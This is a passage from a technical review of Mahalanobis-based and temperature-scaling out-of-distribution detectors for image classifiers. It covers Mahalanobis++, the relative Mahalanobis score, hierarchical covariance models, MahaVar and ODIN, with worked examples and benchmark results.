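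$$d_c^2(tz) = t^2\, z^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; 2t\,\hat\mu_c^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \hat\mu_c^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\mu_c$$

As $t$ shrinks to zero, the first two terms vanish. The last term, the class mean's squared Mahalanobis length, doesn't depend on the input. If this value is below the rejection threshold for even one class, the detector accepts every feature that is close enough to zero.

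In high dimensions, a feature vector of zero can easily be closer to the class means than real ID features are. An invented example has 1,000 feature components, a shared covariance equal to the identity matrix, and class means that all have length 20. The squared distance of an ID feature from its class mean averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, so a threshold of about 1,074 accepts 95% of ID inputs. A feature vector of zero has a squared distance of only $20^2 = 400$ from every class mean, so the detector rates it as more familiar than practically any real example.

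An OOD feature of length 40 at right angles to all the class means has a squared distance of $1{,}600 + 400 = 2{,}000$, and the detector rejects it. At half that length, its squared distance is $400 + 400 = 800$, and the detector accepts it.

The classes in this example are exactly Gaussian, so the failure does not require heavy tails. A Gaussian's density is highest at its centre, but in 1,000 dimensions almost no samples fall near there. The Mahalanobis score still keeps rising all the way to the centre. Heavy tails can worsen the failure, because the threshold has to move outwards to keep accepting 95% of ID inputs.

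Müller and Hein demonstrated the effect on SwinV2-B by scaling the features of the NINCO images and leaving the ImageNet features unchanged. The detector accepted none of the OOD images when their features were twice the original length, and all of them at any length from about half the original down to zero.

Black or single-colour images can produce such short features without artificial scaling, because they contain little variation for the network to respond to. This helps explain why earlier studies found that the Mahalanobis score failed on synthetic images that should be easy to detect.

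NINCO photographs, by contrast, tended to have longer features than ImageNet images across the networks that Müller and Hein examined, although many of SwinV2-B's NINCO features were comparatively short. Earlier work had reported that OOD features are typically shorter than ID ones, and some detectors use feature length as the score. With ordinary pretrained networks, such a detector would encounter some OOD inputs with short features and others with long ones.

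### Mahalanobis++

The remedy is to discard the length before fitting the Gaussians. Müller and Hein call the resulting detector Mahalanobis++. It works as follows:

1. It divides every training feature by its length, $\hat z = z/\|z\|$, which places all of them on a sphere of radius one.
2. It estimates the class means and the tied covariance from these normalised features.
3. It divides the feature of each new input by its length in the same way.
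4. It returns minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of the new class means.

The method is post-hoc, has no parameter to tune and needs no OOD data.

After normalisation, multiplying a feature by a positive constant no longer changes its score. In the invented example, ID features have a length of about $\sqrt{1{,}400} \approx 37$, so normalisation reduces each variance to about $1/1{,}400$ and the squared length of each class mean to about $400/1{,}400$. The OOD feature then has a squared distance of roughly $(1 + 400/1{,}400) \times 1{,}400 = 1{,}800$, whatever its original length, while ID features still average 1,000.

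Normalisation was already common in other detectors, including KNN, and some researchers had combined it with the Mahalanobis distance in networks they trained on normalised features. Müller and Hein applied it to networks trained without normalisation, where it was less obvious that it would help.

Normalised features lie on a sphere, so they can't be exactly Gaussian, but they were closer to a normal distribution in the quantile plots, and the class variances became more alike. At the 95% threshold on SwinV2-B, Mahalanobis++ rejected ID images from 728 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, compared with 634 for the ordinary Mahalanobis score. Rejecting 5% at random from 50 images per class would affect about 920 classes, so the rejections were still concentrated in some classes.

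The table combines the deviation scores with FPR95 averaged over five OOD datasets. All seven networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Network | Deviation before | Deviation after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B16-augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B16-miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 47.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-B16-augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| EVA02-B14 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5% | 21.0% |
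| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| DeiT3-B16 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 39.8% | 32.5% |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |

In the six networks whose deviation score fell after normalisation, FPR95 fell too. The deviation score is much less useful for comparing networks. Before normalisation, EVA02-B14 had four times the deviation of ViT-B16-augreg and almost the same FPR95. ViT-B16-miil had less than half the deviation of SwinV2-B and a higher FPR95. The poor Gaussian fit may account for much of the gain from normalisation, but it doesn't explain why the Mahalanobis score works better on some networks than others.

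### The test on 44 ImageNet models

Müller and Hein compared the two scores on 44 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, from small convolutional networks to large transformers. The OOD data were the five OpenOOD datasets for ImageNet. Among the other detectors was ViM, which measures how much of a feature lies outside the main subspace of the training features and converts this into an extra logit for "unfamiliar". The averages over all 44 models were:

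| Detector | FPR95, all five | FPR95, near-OOD | FPR95, far-OOD | AUROC, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 65.6% | 44.0% | 85.0% |
| KNN | 48.9% | 69.5% | 35.1% | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% | 89.1% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 62.7% | 28.1% | 89.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% | 91.2% |

Mahalanobis++ had a lower FPR95 than the ordinary score on 41 of the 44 models and was the best detector on 30. The relative Mahalanobis score came closest on average, at 41.8%. KNN also discards feature length but does not use a covariance matrix, and its FPR95 was much higher, which suggests that removing length only partly explains why Mahalanobis++ works. Mahalanobis++ still accepted more than half of the near-OOD images.

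Several of the OOD datasets contain some images of ImageNet classes. NINCO excludes such images, and on NINCO alone the average improvement was larger, from 53.8% to 42.9%.

The biggest improvement was on ResNet50-supcon, where FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. A detector that guesses at random has an FPR95 of 95%, so the original score was no better than chance on this network. The network was trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. This loss normally compares features after scaling them to length one, which would leave their original length uncontrolled. On two contrastively trained CIFAR-10 ResNets, FPR95 also fell, from 81.8% to 18.6% and from 78.7% to 17.6%. Leaving out ResNet50-supcon reduces the average gain on ImageNet from 7.6 to about 6.6 points, so the overall result doesn't depend on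 this one model.

Normalisation made detection worse on three models. FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% on ViT-B16-In21k-augreg, from 21.0% to 23.9% on the larger ViT-L16-In21k-augreg, and from 49.5% to 52.0% on ResNet50.

The two transformers already had features of fairly even length, so normalisation had little to correct. This evenness came from the details of training. ViT-B16-In21k-augreg2 started from the same pretrained weights as ViT-B16-In21k-augreg but used a different learning rate and different augmentations during fine-tuning on ImageNet. It was slightly more accurate, but its feature lengths varied widely, and its FPR95 before normalisation was 54.2%, more than twice that of ViT-B16-In21k-augreg.

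ResNet50's average combines two opposite changes. Its FPR95 improved from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD data but worsened from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD data. ResNet101 had the same split, with near-OOD improving from 73.1% to 58.7% and far-OOD worsening from 27.7% to 33.4%. In these networks, feature length apparently helped detect images very different from the training data.

### Smaller images and synthetic images

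On CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein tested eight networks against six OOD datasets. Average FPR95 fell from 52.52% to 44.13%, compared with 51.30% for ViM and 50.86% for KNN, and every network improved. The average gain of 8.4 points is slightly larger than the 7.6 points on ImageNet, although they describe the differences on CIFAR-100 as smaller.

The averages combine two very different groups of networks. After normalisation, the five networks developed for larger images and then adapted to CIFAR-100 were all below 43%, with the best at 18.58%. The three smaller convolutional networks, a ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 and a ResNeXt, stayed between 67% and 75%, so most OOD images still went undetected on them.

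The synthetic tests use 17 kinds of artificial image, including noise and single colours. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is 10% or more. Normalisation reduced the Mahalanobis score's failures from 10 to none with SwinV2-B's features, and from 14 to none with features from a transformer pretrained by CLIP, a method that learns from images and their captions.

In Müller and Hein's synthetic tests of 39 models, Mahalanobis++ raised the number of models with no failures from four to 19, but it still failed at least one test on the other 20. ConvNeXt-B went from 16 failures to 15, and DeiT3-B16 from 14 to 15. Both were trained on ImageNet-1K without a larger pretraining set, as were most of the other models with remaining failures. Short features can't be the cause of failures that persist after normalisation. On these networks, some artificial images evidently produce features that point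 in a similar direction to those of in-distribution images.

### What normalisation discards

A feature can be written as its length $r$ times a direction $u$. The logit of class $c$ is then $r\,w_c^\top u + b_c$. Apart from the effect of the constants $b_c$, a longer feature in the same direction increases the differences between logits, which usually makes the classifier more confident. Mahalanobis++ ignores $r$, so it can't detect an unfamiliar input whose feature has an ordinary direction but an abnormal length.

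Janiak and colleagues treat full normalisation as one setting on a continuous scale. They replace each feature by

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}$$

which keeps its direction and changes its length to $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the feature alone, and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. A value of 0.5 replaces the length by its square root, which reduces the differences without removing them, and a negative value exaggerates them. They tried values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and found that the best one varied widely between networks and between OOD datasets.

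Their results also show a smaller benefit from full normalisation. Over 21 models and the same five OOD datasets, average FPR95 was 40.4% for the ordinary score and 37.6% for Mahalanobis++, almost the same as ViM's 37.7%. Normalisation again worsened FPR95 for ViT-B16-In21k-augreg, from 35.7% to 38.7%, and for its larger version, from 25.3% to 28.2%. It also slightly worsened results for EVA02-L and DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels.

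Both groups list the same published weights for EVA02-L. Müller and Hein measured an ImageNet accuracy of 90.1% and an FPR95 that fell from 19.7% to 17.7%, while Janiak and colleagues measured an accuracy of 84.8% and an FPR95 that rose from 37.0% to 37.8%. Differences this large suggest that the groups prepared the images or extracted the features differently, which seems to explain part of their disagreement. Both studies found harm to the two augreg transformers, so that harm is better established than the harm to EVA02-L.

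A rule for choosing $\beta$ must work without OOD examples to be useful. Janiak and colleagues propose one based on two properties of the ID features: the number of directions in which neighbouring features spread, and how quickly the variance within classes declines from one principal component to the next. They multiply the two for each $\beta$ and pick the value where the product has its most pronounced peak or trough. This lowered average FPR95 to 37.2%, only 0.4 points better than always using $\beta = 1$. On EVA02-L, the rule gave 40.2%, worse than either fixed setting. Full normalisation is therefore hard to beat as a default, though it is rarely the best setting for a given network.

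*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Mahalanobis++ beat the ordinary Mahalanobis score in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and in 61% on fine-tuned vision transformers, but it was rarely among the scores statistically indistinguishable from the best. On ImageNet, with 47 pretrained models, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other, while the ordinary version was best in 6%. These rankings are not directly comparable with the FPR95 figures above, because the main metrics cover all thresholds and OOD images were compared only with ID images that the network had classified correctly.

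Researchers have since used normalised features outside the standard benchmarks. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies the method to tissue images but measures the distance to the predicted class, so that each class can have its own threshold. The choice of layer still matters with normalised features. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* reports that, on surgical images, Mahalanobis++ separated ID from OOD data very differently with features from early and late layers.

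Mahalanobis++ also keeps only the distance to the nearest class. *MahaVar* adds a term for the variance of the distances to all classes. An ID feature is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, which gives a high variance, while the distances of an OOD feature tend to be more even. MahaVar detected OOD inputs better than Mahalanobis++ on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its theory assumes that all class means are equally far apart, which requires at least 999 feature dimensions for 1,000 classes. The ViT-B transformer has only 768, and its distance variances differed less clearly between ID and OOD features.

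## Relative distance and class-specific covariance

Mahalanobis++ rescales the features and then fits the same Gaussian model, while other researchers have changed the model itself. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) observed in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* that the Mahalanobis score is very effective on far-OOD inputs but often fails on near-OOD ones. They proposed comparing an input's distance to the nearest class with its distance to the training data as a whole.

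### A ratio of two densities

The method fits one extra Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their labels. Let $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\Sigma_0$ be its mean and covariance, and $d_0^2$ the squared Mahalanobis distance of a feature to it. The relative Mahalanobis score is

$$R(x) = \max_c \left(d_0^2 - d_c^2\right)$$

Because $d_0^2$ is the same for every class, the nearest class is the same as before. The score is post-hoc, has no parameter to tune and needs no OOD data. Writing both distances as log densities gives

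$$d_0^2 - d_c^2 = 2\log\frac{p(z \mid c)}{p_0(z)} + \log\frac{|\hat\Sigma|}{|\hat\Sigma_0|}$$

where $p_0$ is the density of the extra Gaussian. The last term is a constant, so the relative score ranks inputs by how much more probable their features are under the nearest class than under this general background.

### The two-class example, continued

The earlier example had two equally common classes with means $(0,0)$ and $(6,0)$ and a shared covariance of $\mathrm{diag}(4,\,0.25)$, so the overall mean is $(3,0)$. Along the first axis, each class mean lies 3 from this mean, which adds $3^2 = 9$ to the within-class variance of 4. The class means coincide along the second axis, so the variance there stays at 0.25. The overall covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(13,\,0.25)$.

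| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to overall Gaussian | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=(2,0)$ | 1 | 0.08 | −0.92 |
| $b=(0,2)$ | 16 | 16.69 | 0.69 |
| $(0,20)$ | 1,600 | 1,600.69 | 0.69 |
| $m=(3,0)$ | 2.25 | 0 | −2.25 |

By the Mahalanobis score, $a$ is far more familiar than $b$, and the relative score reverses that order. Point $b$ is four standard deviations out along the second axis, which adds 16 to both distances and cancels in the subtraction, so the relative score would be the same if $b$ were ten times as far out along that axis.

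The same cancellation happens in any number of dimensions. The overall covariance is the sum of the shared class covariance and the covariance of the class means. In coordinates where both are diagonal, take a direction with variance $\lambda$ within classes and $\tau$ between class means. A squared deviation then counts towards the relative score with weight

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{1}{\lambda+\tau}$$

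which is zero if $\tau = 0$. The means of $K$ classes can differ in at most $K-1$ independent directions, so with CIFAR-10 at most nine directions of a 512-dimensional feature affect the score. These are also the directions that determine the class probabilities of the Gaussian classifier. In the example, the relative score puts $b$, $a$ and $m$ in the same order as their softmax confidences of 0.99, 0.82 and 0.50.

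The two scores still differ far from the classes. At $(-20,0)$ the softmax confidence is almost 1, while the relative score is about −59. The relative score can therefore detect an extreme input if the input is extreme in a direction in which the classes differ.

### What the correction gains on near-OOD inputs

Ignoring most directions helps if they contain only noise. Ren and colleagues showed this with artificial features of 1,024 independent components, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. Two known classes had means of −1 and 1 in the first component, and the OOD inputs had means of −3 and 3. The other 1,023 components had the same distribution for all inputs.

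An OOD input in this simulation is typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean along the first axis, which adds about $8^2 = 64$ to its squared distance. For ID inputs, the squared distance averages about 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so random variation often hides the extra 64. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 83.13%. The relative score, in which the 1,023 shared components cancel, separated ID and OOD inputs perfectly.

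Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset. In the 120 directions with the most variance, OOD features were clearly farther from the class means than ID features. In the remaining directions, ID and OOD features were about equally far from the means, but these directions contributed a large part of the total distance. Subtracting the background distance reduced their contribution to nearly zero and raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%.

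The main experiments also covered data other than images. In the genomics test, the network classifies DNA sequences of 250 base pairs into ten classes of bacteria, and the OOD sequences come from 60 other classes. CLINC tests whether a model can recognise requests that match none of its known user intents. BERT is a language model, which Ren and colleagues pretrained on DNA for the genomics test. The table gives a selection of the AUROCs:

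| Network | ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| Trained from scratch | Genomics | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| ViT, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | – |
| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC | 75.48% | 91.98% | – |
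| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 99.87% | 98.82% | 99.50% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Genomics | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |

The relative score beat the Mahalanobis score in all three tests with networks trained from scratch. It also did so in all eight tests with pretrained networks that had not been fine-tuned, by 3 to 16.5 points. Its lead over the softmax baseline, MSP, was much smaller, at most 2.5 points with the networks trained from scratch. Much of the improvement on near-OOD inputs therefore only closes the gap between the Mahalanobis score and that baseline.

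After fine-tuning on the ID classes, the relative score was slightly worse than the Mahalanobis score in three of six tests. Ren and colleagues suspect that training with labels removes many of the features that do not distinguish the classes, which leaves little to cancel. The genomics test was the clear exception. (For BiT, a pretrained ResNet, the paper lists identical CIFAR-100 results before and after fine-tuning, so one pair may be a copying error.)

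The genomics results also depended on when training stopped. For the network trained from scratch, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell from 66.19% at step 50,000 to 53.10% at step 500,000, even as test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off. During BERT's fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis score briefly reached 77.49%, higher than the relative score's final 72.04%. Identifying that point would have required OOD data, and stopping there would have produced a less accurate classifier.

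### What it loses elsewhere

The directions that cancel in the relative distance can be the ones that reveal a far-OOD input. Kamoi and Kobayashi could separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 using either the low-variance directions alone or a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. Ren and colleagues tested a single Gaussian with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and measured an AUROC of 52.88%, barely above chance. Leaving out the highest-variance directions made detection worse in this test but made no difference with SVHN.

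Müller and Hein included the relative score in their comparison of 44 ImageNet models, and their ResNets show both effects. NINCO is a near-OOD dataset, while three of the five datasets in the full average are far-OOD. The figures are FPR95:

| Network | Test | Mahalanobis | Relative | Mahalanobis++ | Relative, length-one features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | NINCO | 69.9% | 58.2% | 61.0% | 56.9% |
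| ResNet50 | All five datasets | 49.5% | 62.5% | 52.0% | 70.4% |
| SwinV2-B | NINCO | 58.2% | 48.2% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| SwinV2-B | All five datasets | 41.6% | 36.9% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| Mean of 44 models | NINCO | 53.8% | 49.2% | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| Mean of 44 models | All five datasets | 42.5% | 41.8% | 34.9% | 38.9% |

On ResNet50, subtracting the background improved FPR95 by almost 12 points on NINCO but worsened the five-dataset average by 13. ResNet101 and ResNet152 showed the same pattern. Across all 44 models, the relative score gained 4.6 points on NINCO and less than one point overall, so it gained nothing on average on the other four datasets.

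Scaling features to length one before computing the relative score lowered its mean FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%. It helped on 39 of the 44 models, all except ResNet50, ResNet101, ResNet152 and the two augreg transformers that Mahalanobis++ had also failed to improve. The combination was still four points worse than Mahalanobis++ and had no advantage even on NINCO. The two corrections seem to overlap, because an unusually long feature increases both the distance to the nearest class and the distance to the overall Gaussian, so the subtraction already removes part of the effect of length. After normalisation removes that effect, the subtraction mainly discards information.

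Another remedy is to drop low-variance directions. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) did this in *ReMaD* for image models pretrained with CLIP and similar methods, without training them on the ID data. They argue that a new dataset may leave many of a general model's features unused, and that dividing by their tiny variances magnifies noise. Their method keeps the directions that hold 95% or 99% of the within-class variance, using a fixed rule to choose between the two thresholds. It beat both the Euclidean and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 near-OOD and far-OOD comparisons. They did not compare it with the relative score, which selects directions by how much the classes differ rather than by variance.

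### The relative score as the probability of a new class

*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) gave a second justification for the relative score, based on the Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model with no fixed limit on the number of clusters. Under this model, every new point has some probability of belonging to a cluster that has not produced any data yet. If the known clusters are the training classes, that probability can serve directly as an OOD score.

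For $K$ classes with $n$ training examples each, the log odds that an input belongs to a known class are

$$\log \sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{p(z \mid \mathcal{D}_c)}{p_{\text{new}}(z)} \;-\; \log\frac{\alpha}{n}$$

Here $p(z \mid \mathcal{D}_c)$ is the density of another member of class $c$, given the class's training examples $\mathcal{D}_c$, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the density of a member of an unseen class, averaged over all the places where such a class might lie. A larger $\alpha$ makes new classes more likely. Changing $\alpha$ moves the threshold but does not change the ranking of the inputs.

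Each ratio in the sum compares a class with a background, as the relative score does. The mixture model adds the ratios of all classes, whereas the relative score uses only the largest. The logarithms of the sum and the largest ratio differ by at most $\log K$, or about 6.9 for 1,000 classes, and they differ by that much only if the input fits all classes equally well.

Linderman and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the logarithm of the sum differs from half the relative score by at most $\log K$ plus an arbitrarily small margin, apart from a constant. The proof assumes classes of equal size with one shared covariance, class means drawn from a Gaussian, and features whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. It also requires many examples per class and a spread within classes that is small compared with the overall spread in every direction.

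That last condition is hard to meet. The within-class variance equals the overall variance along any direction in which the class means do not differ, such as the second axis of the two-class example. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has a 512-dimensional feature space, and the two variances are equal along at least 503 orthogonal directions in it.

The two scores nevertheless gave similar results. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the AUROCs of the relative score and the mixture model with tied covariance differed by at most 0.01 points. For these datasets, Linderman and colleagues estimated the expected spread of class means from the observed means, which makes $p_{\text{new}}$ the same as the Gaussian fitted to all the data. On ImageNet, they used the covariance of all the data, and the near-OOD results differed by 0.75 points.

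### Between one covariance and a thousand

The mixture model also offers a way to drop the assumption of a shared covariance. To test that assumption, Linderman and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in the features of a vision transformer, reduced to 128 dimensions. They measured the difference between two matrices by

$$d(\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2) = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\log \lambda_i\right)^2}$$

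where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_1^{-1}\Sigma_2$. The result is zero if the matrices are equal. Even with identical true covariances, estimates from a limited number of images would differ somewhat, so they also simulated 1,000 estimates from Gaussian classes with one shared covariance. The real classes differed from each other systematically more than the simulated ones. Heavy tails can also make estimates vary more than this simulation allows for, so the excess may not come entirely from different covariances.

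A class with above-average variance in one direction usually had above-average variance in nearly all directions, so some classes were more spread out overall than others.

Fitting a separate matrix to each class would require estimating 295,296 distinct entries for a 768-dimensional feature, from roughly 1,200 images. Linderman and colleagues used hierarchical models instead, which treat the class covariances as variations on a common one. In their "full" model, the estimate for class $c$ is approximately

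$$\tilde\Sigma_c = \frac{m\,\hat\Sigma + N_c\,\hat\Sigma_c}{m + N_c}$$

where $\hat\Sigma_c$ is the covariance of the class's own $N_c$ examples. The number $m$ is the weight of the shared matrix, counted in examples. A very large $m$ gives the tied model and a small one gives nearly separate matrices. The method learns $m$ from the ID training data, by maximising the probability of those data under the model.

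Two simpler models first transform the features so that the shared covariance is diagonal, then estimate only variances for each class. The diagonal model treats each direction separately. The coupled model adds one scale factor per class, which raises or lowers all of that class's variances together.

The table gives AUROCs on the OpenOOD datasets. The CIFAR results come from ResNet-18 networks and the ImageNet results from the vision transformer.

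| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 85.41% | 90.15% | 58.86% | 69.29% | 78.97% | 92.57% |
| Relative | 89.83% | 92.42% | 80.17% | 82.97% | 80.03% | 92.59% |
| Full | 90.63% | 93.50% | 79.22% | 81.20% | 70.66% | 86.31% |
| Diagonal | 89.14% | 90.86% | 79.22% | 82.88% | 80.60% | 90.85% |
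| Coupled | 88.30% | 90.70% | 78.05% | 79.29% | 80.98% | 90.72% |

Switching from the Mahalanobis to the relative score made a much bigger difference than giving each class its own covariance. On CIFAR-100, the switch added 21 points for near-OOD detection and almost 14 for far-OOD. The relative score also improved all the far-OOD averages here, so the losses on Müller and Hein's ResNets are not universal.

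The full model was the best on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 examples, and by far the worst on ImageNet. Linderman and colleagues attribute the ImageNet result to overfitting and to using a single weight $m$ for every direction. When they reduced the number of feature dimensions, the full model stopped improving at about 128.

The coupled model scored almost one point higher than the relative score on near-OOD ImageNet data but nearly two points lower on far-OOD data. The near-OOD gain depended on the preliminary transformation, since with the transformer's original features the coupled model reached 79.48%, against 79.98% for the relative score. Used as a classifier, it also had a lower ImageNet accuracy than the tied model, at 76.52% compared with 80.41%. A post-hoc detector can avoid this loss of accuracy by keeping the original network's predictions.

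*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) describes an alternative that adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically. In four near-OOD comparisons with a ResNet-18, the adjustment lowered the Mahalanobis score's average FPR95 from 73.30% to 62.48%. It also improved the relative score.

### Using the distances to all classes

*MahaVar*, from May 2026, adds the variance of the distances to all classes to the Mahalanobis++ score:

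$$S(x) = -\min_c d_c^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\!\left[d_c^2\right]$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets the weight of the variance. The reasoning relies on neural collapse, in which, late in training, the features of each class contract towards their mean and the class means become equally far apart. Suppose that any two of $K$ class means are a distance $s$ apart. A feature at one of the means has a squared distance of 0 to that mean and $s^2$ to each of the others, so the variance of its squared distances is $(K-1)s^4/K^2$. A feature equally far from all the means has a variance of zero.

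A deviation that adds the same amount to every class distance does not change their variance. In the two-class example, the variance is 2.25 for $a$, 20.25 for $b$ and zero for $m$, and moving $b$ to $(0,20)$ leaves its variance at 20.25. The variance alone would therefore reverse the order of $a$ and $b$, as the relative score does. MahaVar adds a small multiple of the variance to the full Mahalanobis score, so a large deviation along the second axis still lowers the combined score.

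The table compares MahaVar with Mahalanobis++, averaged over each benchmark's OOD datasets:

| ID dataset and network | AUROC, Mahalanobis++ | AUROC, MahaVar | FPR95, Mahalanobis++ | FPR95, MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.80% | 91.12% | 49.64% | 45.56% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 82.75% | 83.80% | 70.33% | 68.03% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 87.05% | 88.24% | 45.11% | 41.27% |
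| ImageNet, Swin-B | 88.29% | 89.49% | 48.26% | 44.50% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 87.90% | 88.20% | 48.90% | 48.45% |

Averaged over the three ImageNet networks, FPR95 fell from 47.42% to 44.74%. The largest improvement was on iNaturalist, a far-OOD dataset of plant photographs, where FPR95 fell from 22.22% to 16.12%. It fell by less than three points on each of the near-OOD datasets and rose slightly on Textures.

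ViT-B gained almost nothing, and the ordinary Mahalanobis score did just as well, with an FPR95 of 48.42%. Under the idealised geometry, the variance is proportional to the share of a feature's squared length that lies in the space spanned by the class means. ViT-B has too few feature dimensions for that geometry. If its 1,000 class means span the whole feature space, the share is 100% for every input and can't separate ID from OOD.

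The variance alone is a weak score, with an average AUROC of 59.91% on ImageNet. MahaVar also needs a suitable $\alpha$, which was chosen using OOD validation images, while Mahalanobis++ has nothing to tune. On ResNet-50, raising $\alpha$ from its best value of 0.05 to 0.2 cut the validation AUROC from 92.75% to 89.30%. Tuning does not explain the whole gain, because a ratio-based version without $\alpha$ reached an FPR95 of 39.96% on ResNet-50, slightly better than the tuned score.

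## ODIN: temperature scaling and input gradients

ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks), which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a large number, called the temperature, and it moves the input slightly in the direction that raises the score. Unlike Mahalanobis scores, ODIN doesn't require class means or a covariance matrix estimated from the training data.

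### What the temperature does

With $K$ classes and logits $\ell_c$, the score at temperature $T$ is

$$S(x;T) = \max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives MSP. The temperature never changes which class has the highest probability, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher score. Suppose a ten-class network gives a photograph of a dog a logit of 10 for "dog", 8 for "cat" and 0 for the other eight classes. It gives an unfamiliar image a logit of 6 for one class and 0 for the other nine.

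| Temperature | Score of the dog | Score of the unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.1008 | 0.1005 |

MSP gives the unfamiliar image a higher score than the dog image because the dog image loses probability to "cat". At the higher temperatures, the dog image scores higher. The logits in this example are invented, but Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. For a dog image, the logit for "cat" was close to the one for "dog" and the logits for vehicles were far lower. For a crop from Tiny ImageNet, one logit was large and the rest were close together.

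An expansion shows what the score measures at high temperatures. Let $d_c = \ell_{\max} - \ell_c$ be the gap between the largest logit and that of class $c$. Then

$$\frac{1}{S(x;T)} = \sum_c e^{-d_c/T} = K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_c d_c + \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_c d_c^2 - \dots$$

When $T$ is much larger than the gaps, only the first two terms matter. The gaps add up to $K(\ell_{\max} - \bar\ell)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the mean logit, so

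$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{G(x)}{T}\right), \qquad G(x) = \ell_{\max} - \bar\ell$$

ODIN without the input step therefore ranks inputs by the largest logit minus the mean logit. In the example, $G$ is 8.2 for the dog and 5.4 for the unfamiliar image. All scores are close to $1/K$, but this doesn't affect detection because only their order matters.

A moderately high temperature can be worse than a very high one because of the third term of the expansion. Among images with the same $G$, ID images tended to have the larger sum of squared gaps, which lowers their score. Raising $T$ shrinks this penalty faster than the contribution of $G$. The benefit levelled off above a temperature of about 100, and Liang and colleagues proved that the detection error converges to a constant. The expansion doesn't describe MSP, because at $T = 1$ the gaps are too large for the later terms to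 be negligible.

Temperature scaling can also calibrate a classifier, making its confidence match its accuracy. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that calibration uses a much lower temperature than ODIN does. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, calibrated probabilities improved on MSP's far-OOD AUROC by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.3 points on ImageNet-1K.

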